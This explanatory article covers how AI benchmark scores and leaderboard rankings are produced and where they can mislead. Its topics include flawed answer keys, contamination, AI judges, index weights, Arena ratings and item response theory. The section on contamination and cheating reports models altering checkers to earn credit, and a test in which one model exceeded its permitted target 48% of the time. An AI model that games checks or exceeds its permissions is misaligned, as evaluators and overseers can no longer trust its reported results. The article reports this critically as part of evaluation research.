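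If a fraction e of the questions have wrong answer keys or broken wording, the maximum score falls to 1 − e, and the correction is:

corrected score = s / (1 − e)

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs, yet Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version at 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4, the hardest set. A flawless model could therefore be expected to score at most 57% on Tiers 1–3 and 60% on Tier 4. Correcting for this raises a score of 40% on Tiers 1–3 to 70%, and a score of 30% on Tier 4 to 50%.

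The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 128 faulty problems out of an original 300, of which 123 were corrected and 5 deleted. A model that scored 40% on the original set had solved 120 of the 172 sound problems, or about 70%. Its true score is also about 70% if it would do as well on the faulty problems once they were repaired. If those problems are harder and it would solve only 40% of them, its true score is about 57%.

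Retesting the models on repaired questions is better than relying on the formula. Epoch AI released the corrected version in June 2026 and uses only the new score for any model tested on both versions. The repairs raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. So the errors distorted comparisons between models less than they distorted claims about how much of the mathematics the models could do. A trend line that joined old scores to new ones without correction would show a jump in June caused by the repairs.

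### Budgets, attempts and settings

A model can often do better with more time to think, but the tester has to set a limit. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI allows a million tokens per problem, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. At 660,000 tokens, the test harness prompts the model to submit an answer. A model that needs 1.1 million tokens to solve a problem gets the same zero as one that could never solve it. Costa points out that fixed budgets can understate what models can do and can change their ranking, since some gain more than others from extra computing.

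More reasoning effort does not always raise a run's cost or its score. In the adapter, each step up in Astra's reasoning effort made the whole run cheaper, probably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves. In the standard harness, Astra scored worse at low effort than with no reasoning at all.

Extra attempts raise scores too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 problems, one through the web app and one through Epoch AI's usual harness. Each run solved six problems, or 13%. Together they solved eight, or 17%, which is the model's "pass@2", the share it solves at least once in two attempts. If every attempt had an independent chance p of success, the share solved in k attempts would be:

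pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.125 and k = 2, this gives 23%, or about 11 problems. The actual figure was lower because GPT-5 Pro solved four of the same problems in both runs. It could solve some of the problems but not most of them, so a second attempt helped less than the formula predicts. Pass@k is a reasonable measure when someone can easily check which attempt worked, as with a computer-checked proof, but it overstates the model's ability when nobody can tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

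A benchmark score also depends on which setting is reported. Astra scores 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort but 38.6% at medium, and a customer who uses medium effort gets the weaker performance. Epoch AI uses each model's best result across settings for its capability index because it wants to measure the upper end of what the model can do.

Reporting only the best result also tends to inflate the score through luck. If six settings are equally good and each score has a typical random error of two points, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Astra's six adapter scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, so a small part of the record may be due to this kind of luck.

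Companies' own tables need extra care because the scores in them can change after publication. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found five altered figures. Sol's score on ExploitBench, a security test, had risen from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. The listed FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. That may be true, but the difference between 78% and 83% is enough to change the ranking of closely matched models.

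### Contamination, cheating and AI judges

Contamination occurs when test material gets into a model's training data, so the model can reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out. ARC Prize found signs of it in Google's Gemini 3. Older ARC tests store colors as numbers, and Gemini 3's reasoning used the correct code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the code wasn't in the prompt. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material, but this doesn't show how much that exposure raised its score.

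A more direct way to measure contamination is to compare a model's scores on questions its developer has seen and questions it hasn't. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved three of the 28 (11%) and five of the 20 (25%). Contamination should make the score higher on the 28, so this result is mildly reassuring, though the numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect.

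Even when a benchmark's questions are secret, a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them. ARC Prize believes this happened with its first two tests, intentionally or not. A model trained this way does well on the hidden questions without having seen them, but its score no longer shows how it handles unfamiliar problems.

Models can also get credit without doing the task. For example, a coding model might alter the program that checks its work. If it solves 60 of 100 tasks and tricks the checker on 10 of the other 40, it scores 70%. Costa's audit of AI measurements, which includes METR's tests of long tasks, lists findings of such cheating alongside corrections and contamination.

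OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of a closely related behavior, in which a model given difficult or impossible tasks could go beyond the target it had permission to work on. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. The test was designed to elicit this behavior, so subtracting 48% from Sol's other scores would not correct them. The rates do show that two successive models can differ greatly in how often they break a test's rules, which could distort a comparison between them in either direction.

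AI judges add a different kind of error. Many tests have answers that a simple program can't mark, so testers use another model, as the makers of Humanity's Last Exam did. If the judge rejects a fraction m of right answers and accepts a fraction w of wrong ones, then a model with true score s gets:

reported score = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)w

If a model's true score is 70%, a lenient judge that rejects 2% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones would report 71.6%. A strict judge that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones would report 63.6%. Costa cites research in which the same set of answers received different scores when the researchers replaced the AI judge.

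The FrontierMath audit roughly shows how far an AI-assisted check of a benchmark can be from the final result. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that human reviewers would go through them. The version released a month later fixed or removed 42% of the problems. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since some of the later corrections may have been for less serious errors.

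Ordinary grading programs also make mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January a fault in the grader for one problem affected earlier scores, and that regrading showed GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 had solved that problem. The test has 48 problems, so each is worth about two percentage points.

### What the remedies cost

The usual defense against contamination is to keep test questions private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the ARC Prize Foundation reports top scores only from unpublished sets. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the private games are harder and deliberately different. The public games are useless for ranking models, since ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

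Good hidden questions are expensive to produce. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 people to end up with 135, and paid each participant at least $115 a session, so participant fees alone came to at least about $56,000. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking for mistakes, which may be one reason so many errors survived in FrontierMath for over a year. The questions don't stay completely secret either, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. ARC Prize therefore keeps 55 of its private games off those servers and uses them only for its competition.

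Fixed budgets make scores more comparable, but they can cut off a model that was about to succeed. How much this affects the score depends on the scoring rule. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. Under the squared formula, a model that finished just after that point would have scored less than about 4% on the level anyway. FrontierMath gives no partial credit, so the same kind of cutoff can reduce a model's score on a problem from full credit to zero.

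Reporting the settings lets readers see these effects. ARC Prize publishes the costs, running times and model outputs from its public tests, and it now gives both harness scores where it has them. Running every combination is expensive. The twelve Astra runs in the table cost about $359,000, which few academic groups could afford for one model on one benchmark. A much cheaper step, suggested to Fortune by Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI, is for companies to say what changed when they revise a published score.

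## How leaderboards turn many results into one ranking

Even under perfectly fair test conditions, each model would have dozens of scores, which leaderboards reduce to a single ranking. Some average each model's results across tests, with a chosen weight for each test. Others use ratings calculated from people's votes on which of two answers is better. In both designs, the people who run the leaderboard make choices that can change which model comes first.

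### What goes into the Artificial Analysis index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 27 October, combines nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for 25%. The firm multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₉s₉

| Category | Test | Weight | What the model has to do | Best result at launch |
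|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Complete tasks from long business projects | Claude Sonnet 5.5, rated 1812 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carry out workflows across business apps | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents | Muse Wonder Full, 33% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Change real software well enough for its maintainer to accept | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
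| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Do technical jobs by typing commands | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Carry out scientific research tasks | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solve research-level physics problems | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Recall facts without making them up | Claude Opus 5.5, net score 48 |
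| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer a refined set of Humanity's Last Exam questions | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

Opus 5.5 had the highest total at launch, 58, followed by Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Claude Fable 5.2 came out two weeks later and has since reached 65. Six models each led at least one test.

Raschka (2026) publishes category scores alongside the official totals in an online gallery of model designs. Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. These scores average 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. The total alone doesn't show that the model scored much higher on knowledge work than on science.

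AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its result isn't a percentage. AI judges check each submission against pass-or-fail criteria. They also compare pairs of submissions to decide which has the better analysis and which looks more professional. The firm combines all this into one rating, similar to a chess player's Elo rating, in which only the gaps between models have meaning. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the conversion to the index's scale:

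Briefcase score = (rating − 500) / 2000, kept between 0 and 1

Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812 becomes 0.656, which adds 9.8 points to its index at the published weight of 15%. A 100-point lead in the rating adds 0.75 index points. The divisor of 2,000 therefore acts as a hidden second weight. If the firm had chosen 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 1.5 points, with no change to the published weight.

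A model's rating can change when new models join the comparison. To keep old totals stable, Artificial Analysis freezes the rating used in each model's index total on the day it adds the model. Two models' totals may therefore use ratings from different dates. The rating on a model's own page can keep changing, so, as Raschka notes, recalculating a total from the published results may not give the official figure.

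Scores also depend on the marking rules. GDP.pdf gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion, and each task has about 13. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 13 on about a third of its attempts. The leading model, which scored 33%, could therefore be meeting most of the criteria.

On AA-Omniscience, the marking rule can change which model is ahead. The test's usual net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores questions the model declines to answer. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives results from an earlier version of the test. The article is from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder, Andrew Ng, has invested in Artificial Analysis. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 54% of the questions right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 43%. Gemini also led on net score, by 13 to 10. But Opus gave false answers to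 only 58% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 88% for Gemini, so it would rank first on that measure.

The index weights accuracy at 10% and avoidance of false answers at 5%. That would put Opus ahead of Gemini, with 6.4 index points (4.3 for accuracy and 2.1 for avoiding false answers) to Gemini's 6.0 (5.4 and 0.6).

A test's influence also depends on how far apart the scores are. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science each have a weight of 15%. Astra beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the best models that anyone can download, by 42% to 28% on FrontierCode and by 63% to 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science. FrontierCode therefore contributes 2.1 points to Astra's overall lead of 25 points, and Terminal-Bench-Science contributes 7.5. A saturated test has almost no influence on the order of the top models, whatever its weight.

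### When the weights decide the winner

Suppose model A scores 80 in coding and 50 in science, while model B scores 60 and 66. With equal weights, A leads by 65 to 63. If coding counts for 40% and science for 60%, B leads by 63.6 to 62. A leads only if coding's weight is above about 44%. This kind of rank reversal can happen whenever each model is better at one of the tests. If A scored higher on both, no choice of weights could put B ahead.

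The order of Opus 5.5 and Astra in version 5 is about as sensitive to the weights. On the two science tests, Opus scored 59% and 61%, and Astra scored 63% and 72%. Their science averages are 59.8 and 66.6, so Opus must have averaged about 3.6 points more than Astra in the other three categories to finish one point ahead. If science counted for about 35% instead of 25%, and the other categories shrank proportionally, the two models would tie. The 35% figure is approximate because the totals are rounded, which alone would allow anything from 25% to 42%, and because Astra's physics score came from a lower effort setting than its total.

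Artificial Analysis uses different weights for different purposes. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes six further indexes for particular fields, built largely from the same tests. AutomationBench-AA counts for 35% of the strategy and operations index but 5% of the law index. The firm bases these weights on how often each capability comes up in real tasks in the field.

That is a better basis than equal quarters, but it requires a field with a known set of tasks, which "intelligence" doesn't have. Equal weights are a reasonable default when nobody knows the right ones, though they don't show that coding and science matter equally. The finance index is a better starting point for forecasting the automation of accounting. Other analysts, such as Epoch AI, estimate each test's difficulty from the scores instead of setting weights by hand.

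### One model, several totals

Artificial Analysis has revised its index repeatedly in 2026, often because the top models had mastered a test.

| Version | Month | Dropped as saturated | Other tests dropped or replaced | New tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | None | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| 4.1 | June | IFBench | Older versions of three tests | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 𝜏³-Banking, GDPval-AA v2 |
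| 4.2 | September | GPQA Diamond | None | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| 4.3 | September | None | 𝜏³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| 5 | October | None | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 hard subset |

The tests removed in January covered general knowledge, competition mathematics and programming problems. By then, GPT-5.2 scored about 97% on the mathematics test, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 90% on MMLU-Pro, the knowledge test.

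Each revision changes the scores of models that haven't changed. Artificial Analysis put Claude Opus 4.8 at 61.4 on 28 May, under version 4.0, and at 56 on 16 June, when it introduced version 4.1. Its later Portuguese page, *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Claude Opus 4.8 (Max)*, lists the model at 42.

The leading score was 51 in January, 61 in May, 63 in August, 53 in September and 58 in October. A chart of these scores would make it look as if AI got much worse between August and September.

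Revisions can also change the measured distance between two models. When Astra came out, it was tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on the index. A day later, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2, in which Astra was four points ahead. In version 4.3, announced later that month, Astra scored 53 and Sol scored 47. OpenAI's measured progress from Sol to Astra was therefore zero, four or six points, depending on the version. Claude Fable 5.1 was five points ahead of Astra at first, but the two were tied in version 4.3.

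One reason is that easy questions shrink the gaps between models' scores. The index now uses only 40 of CritPt v2's 70 physics problems, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models solved on all five attempts. Opus 5.5 scores 61% on the remaining 40, and Astra scores 72%. If both models can solve all 30 of the easy problems, they would score about 78% and 84% on the full set, and dropping those problems would have widened the gap from 6 points to 11. The newer tests may also suit Astra better, but the total scores don't show how much of its gain comes from that.

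The same uncertainty affects claims about how far open models trail the leaders. Under version 4.3, the best open model was 3 points behind the leader. Under version 5, the gap is 12 points, or 26 points counting only models that people can already download. Between those versions, the share of the index that uses private questions or answers rose from 45% to 60%. Open models' earlier scores may have depended more on public questions that had appeared in their training data. But the new tests are also harder, and weaker models may just have fallen further behind on them.

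Replacing saturated tests is better than keeping them, but it is a mistake to plot totals from different versions on one trend line. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 for comparisons over time, and Raschka records the version and date next to every score he copies.

### Ratings from votes

Researchers started Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The votes cover open-ended requests that have no official answer, and because there is no fixed set of questions, the prompts change along with what people want from AI.

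A simple win percentage would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a rating R and relates the ratings to the chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

A 100-point gap implies that voters prefer the higher-rated model 64% of the time, so even a clear leader loses many individual comparisons. The figure is 51.4% for a 10-point gap and 91% for a 400-point gap.

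The calculation finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Adding 500 to every rating would leave all the win rates the same, so one model's rating has to be fixed in advance. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* that Arena fixed the rating of an older model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1,114 and counted each tie as half a win and half a loss.

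The treatment of ties affects the size of a model's lead. Suppose model A wins 50 votes against model B, loses 30 and ties 20. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a 60% win rate and a lead of 70 points. Ignoring ties gives A a 62.5% win rate and a lead of 89 points.

Artificial Analysis applies the same formula to GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, with AI judges in place of voters. In May, Opus 4.8 had a rating of 1,890 and led GPT-5.5 by 121 points, which implies a win rate of about 67%. In June the firm upgraded the test and set human experts' performance at 1,000. Opus's rating fell to 1,638, but its lead over GPT-5.5 shrank only to 107 points. Taken literally, the new rating means the judges would prefer Opus's work to an expert's more than 97% of the time. This is weak evidence that human clients would agree, because the judges are AI models.

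Bradley–Terry can also rank two models that were never compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the gaps add up to 200 points, and A should beat C 76% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions for this to work: the votes must be a fair sample, preferences must follow a consistent order, and a chain of comparisons must link every pair of models. It argues that Arena's practices violated some of these conditions.

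### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues examined about two million Arena comparisons involving 243 models. They found that some companies could test many unreleased versions of a model on Arena and then publish a score for only the version they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, so they had both a stake in the outcome and direct experience of the system.

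Choosing the best of many versions inflates the score through luck, just as choosing the best of many settings does. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059.

Arena correctly replied that the margins of error on the identical copies overlapped. Each rating had a margin of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point difference between two copies is unremarkable. But with that much noise, picking the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would inflate the rating by a little over 20 points on average.

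Arena's main defense is that the inflation fades because votes cast after release aren't subject to the same selection. It calculated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in. It also rejected the study's simulated boost of about 100 points because the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. The study's figures support that objection, since it gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

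Arena denied favoring large companies. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

Fresh votes remove the luck, but companies still gain an advantage by choosing whichever version voters like best. Arena sees that as a benefit because it helps companies find and release their best model. It does help readers who want to know which model Arena's visitors prefer, but it is less helpful to those comparing the general ability of companies' models, since a company with 27 tries can tune its choice to the audience. Willison objected to an early response from Arena on similar grounds, writing that hiding the other scores encourages companies to game the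 system and keeps the public from seeing how consistently each company builds good models.

Access to data may matter more than private testing. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open models together received about 30%. When they trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the training helped little on other tasks.

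Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live site. That is a fair reason for caution about the size of the effect, though Singh and colleagues counter that ArenaHard and live-site scores have a 98.6% correlation. The experiment at least shows that a model can get much better at Arena-style questions without getting much better at anything else.

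Arena also shows some models far more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in as many as 34% of a day's comparisons, while a model from the small company Reka appeared in at most 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Uneven exposure makes the ratings of rarely shown models less precise, though it doesn't by itself bias them.

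### Close races and attractive answers

Huang and colleagues tested how much the top rank depends on individual votes. They used an approximation to find the votes with the most influence on the gap between two models' ratings, deleted those votes and recalculated every rating exactly. On one Chatbot Arena dataset, deleting two votes, about 0.003% of the total, changed which model came first.

This is a worst case, since deleting two votes at random would almost never change which model ranks first. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. But ordinary margins of error assume that the votes are a random sample of the preferences that matter, and people choose for themselves whether to vote on Arena. If a handful of careless or dishonest votes can decide first place, it deserves little weight. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert judges and carefully written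 prompts, were more robust.

Voters also reward presentation. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when many users' experience suggested otherwise. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed once the group adjusted for answer length and formatting, such as headings and lists.

The adjustment treats style as a separate influence on each vote in the Bradley–Terry calculation. Suppose being longer gives an answer a 40-point rating advantage, and model A leads model B by 30 points but always writes the longer answer. After the adjustment, A trails B by 10 points.

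Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Arena acknowledges that this analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go along with better answers. Adjusting for length has the same problem. If an answer is longer because it covers something the other missed, the adjustment may remove credit the model deserved. The adjusted ranking probably comes closer to measuring ability, while the original is a better guide to what people enjoy reading.

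### Arrow's theorem and the limits of any ranking

A better formula can't remove all of these problems. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The result also applies to leaderboards if each test counts as a voter that ranks the models. With at least three models and two tests, no rule can turn every possible set of test rankings into one consistent overall ranking and also meet all of these conditions:

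- If A beats B on every test, A ranks above B overall.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tests rank those two, so other models make no difference.
- No single test always determines the overall order.

Majority rule can fail to produce a leader because the pairwise results can form a cycle. Suppose one test ranks three models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B on two of the three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. If three equally large groups of Arena visitors had these preferences, Bradley–Terry would give all three models the same rating and imply a 50% win rate for every pair, even though A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A, each 67% of the time.

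Average rank always produces an order (apart from ties), but the order of two models can depend on which other models are ranked. If model A beats model B on two tests and loses on one, A's ranks add up to 4 and B's to 5, so A leads. Adding two models, C and D, that lose to B on every test can reverse this order. If C and D also lose to A on the two tests A won but beat A on the third, A falls to fourth on that test. A's ranks then add up to 6 and B's still add up to 5, so B leads, even though neither model's answers have changed.

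A weighted average of fixed scores avoids this because it uses the size of each score instead of only the order. Adding C and D to the Artificial Analysis index wouldn't change A's or B's percentage on any test. The exception is AA-Briefcase, whose ratings come from comparisons between models and could shift when models are added, though freezing the ratings limits this. A weighted average also requires someone to decide how much ten points on a coding test are worth relative to ten points on a physics test. Arrow's theorem allows that kind of judgment but gives no way to make it.

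Adding or removing a *test* can still change a ranking based on a weighted average, which creates a trade-off between diverse tests and a stable ranking. If nine tests all rank the models identically, the order stays the same when the weights change or any eight tests are removed, but eight of the tests add nothing to the ranking. Tests that disagree provide more information about the models' different strengths, but they also make the overall order depend more on which tests the index includes.

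Version 5's tests are among the more diverse. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Terminal-Bench 4.0 but scores only 46 overall, 12 points behind Opus 5.5. A leaderboard that gave that test more weight would rate Kimi higher. So a ranking that changes with the weights isn't necessarily badly designed, and a very stable one may mean that the tests all measure much the same thing.

### Reading a gap of one or two points

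Small gaps between models on the index are partly due to chance. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks. If they are a random sample of possible research tasks, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, or 0.9 points on the index. FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the CritPt subset are also small, with 132, 66 and 40 tasks. Together, the four benchmarks give each model's index score a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. Part of this error cancels when two models are compared on the same tasks, and scores would vary less if the same tasks were rerun. But a one-point lead could easily disappear on a new set of similar tasks.

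Changes in grading can affect scores just as much. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced three of its AI graders and updated one test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points without any change to the model.

It therefore makes sense to treat models within about two points of each other as tied, and to look at the individual tests before choosing between them. A model one point behind overall but ten points ahead in physics is probably the better choice for a physicist. A bigger lead is more convincing, especially if it holds in every category and under more than one version of the index.

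On Arena, the equivalent is a gap of about ten rating points, which means the leader wins 51.4% of the time. Distinguishing that from a coin toss would take around 4,600 direct votes between the two models, not counting ties.

Small gaps in score can also come with large gaps in price. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 scores 58 on the index and costs $10.04 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 and costs $1.27. Opus 5.5 therefore costs about eight times as much for three more points. At low effort, it scores 35 and costs $0.98.

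## Placing models and tests on one capability scale

A weighted average of test scores is hard to compare over time once its tests change. Such a change made the top score on the Artificial Analysis index fall by ten points between August and September. Exam boards have long had the same problem, because students sit a different paper each year. A common solution is item response theory, a statistical method that uses test-takers' answers to estimate their ability and the questions' difficulty on one scale. The same mark then indicates higher ability on a hard paper than on an easy one.

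Ho and colleagues adapted this idea to AI by treating each model as a student and each whole benchmark as a question. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google DeepMind funded the paper and two DeepMind researchers helped write it, but the index is an independent product of Epoch AI, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

### From scores to capabilities

The method applies the logistic S-curve to every pair of model and benchmark. In compact form, the expected score is:

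score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ(x) is short for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 2 and a model's capability is 0.5 units above the benchmark's difficulty. The model's expected score is σ(1), or 73%. A model with 0.5 units more capability would score 88%. On a benchmark with the same slope that is 2 units easier, the two models would score 99.3% and 99.8%. Under the formula, a 15-point rise on the harder test and a half-point rise on the easier one therefore represent the same gain in capability. Ho and colleagues measured an improvement of 0.55 units a year for the best models, and at that rate a 0.5-unit gain takes about eleven months.

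The slope reflects how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, a small increase in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the slope is steep. A mixture of very easy and very hard tasks produces a shallow slope.

The formula also allows comparisons between models that have no test in common. Take three benchmarks, each with a slope of 2, and three models with these scores:

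| Model | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 27% | Not tested |
| Bridging | Not tested | 73% | 27% |
| New | Not tested | Not tested | 73% |

If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, the old model's score of 73% on it puts that model's capability at 0.5. The old model scored 27% on the middle test, so that test's difficulty is 0.5 above the model's capability, at 1. The same reasoning puts the bridging model at 1.5, the hard test at 2 and the new model at 2.5. The new model is 2 units ahead of the old one. The formula predicts that the new model would score 99.3% on the easy test and that the old model would score about 5% on the hard one.

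Psychologists call this linking, or placing scores from different tests on a common scale. The link in this example depends entirely on one model. If a better harness had raised the bridging model's score on the hard test from 27% to 40%, the estimates for the hard test and the new model would both have fallen by about 0.3 units, or more than six months of progress. Links are more reliable when many models have taken both tests. Anthropic's internal version of the index has few such links to the public data, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's, according to a page of unofficial notes titled *Epoch AI*.

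In practice the slopes are unknown too. The dataset of 179 models and 38 benchmarks has 255 unknowns (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes) and 1,324 scores from which to estimate them. Ho and colleagues use regularized least squares, which works as follows:

1. The program sets every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1.
2. It predicts all 1,324 scores from the formula, squares each prediction's error and adds up the squares.
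3. It adds a penalty that grows as the estimates become more extreme.
4. It adjusts the estimates to reduce the total, and repeats until it can't reduce it any further.

The penalty is the "regularized" part. Without it, the estimated capability of a model that scored 100% on every test it took would grow forever, because a higher estimate would always bring the predicted scores slightly closer to 100%.

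The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't assume that later models are more capable. Later models still come out higher on the scale (1.60 for GPT-4, 2.28 for o1 and 2.65 for GPT-5).

### Why the scale needs an anchor

Scores alone can't determine the numbers on the scale. A model with a capability of 2.5 has an expected score of 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. Adding 10 to both the capability and the difficulty doesn't change the gap between them, so the expected score stays the same. Doubling the capability and difficulty to 5 and 4 while halving the slope to 1 also gives 73%. Infinitely many scales fit the data equally well, so two runs with slightly different data could give numbers that aren't comparable.

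Ho and colleagues anchor the scale to one benchmark, WinoGrande, a commonsense test from 2019. They set its difficulty to 0, which fixes the zero point, and its slope to 1, which fixes the size of a unit, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale.

Ratios between scores on such a scale are meaningless, as they are for temperatures in Celsius. GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4 scores 1.60, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 66% more capable. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing differences in score with the gap between two familiar models. For example, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, and o1-mini is about half that distance above GPT-4.

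The live index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (originally GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting). In the paper those models are 0.84 units apart, so one of the paper's units is worth about 24 ECI points. Converting the paper's scores for the 15 other well-known models it lists helps show how stable the scale is. Each converted score is within 2.5 points of the model's ECI in September 2026, even though Epoch AI had added many benchmarks and models by then. This isn't independent confirmation, because much of the underlying data is the same, but the differences are much smaller than the ten-point drop on the Artificial Analysis index.

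It is more doubtful whether distances on the scale mean anything. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI to IQ and objects that modeling assumptions determine the size of its intervals. The objection is mathematically correct. Someone could stretch the top half of the scale and bend the S-curves to match, and every predicted score and ranking would stay the same. Equal distances represent equal gains in ability only if ability produces scores along a logistic curve. Straight-line forecasts depend on that assumption much more than rankings do.

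### What the live index does differently

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each unknown instead of one best value. The fit starts with almost no assumption about how capable any model is. A program then draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, drawing a set more often if it makes the actual scores more probable. A model's ECI is its average capability across those draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

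The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If s is the typical error when the expected score is 50%, then at an expected score of p:

typical error = 2s√(p(1 − p))

When s is 10 percentage points, the typical error is 6 points at an expected score of 90% and 2 points at 99%. A noisy benchmark has less influence on the result than a consistent one.

Slopes matter as well. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, the first of ARC Prize's puzzle tests, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes:

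| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

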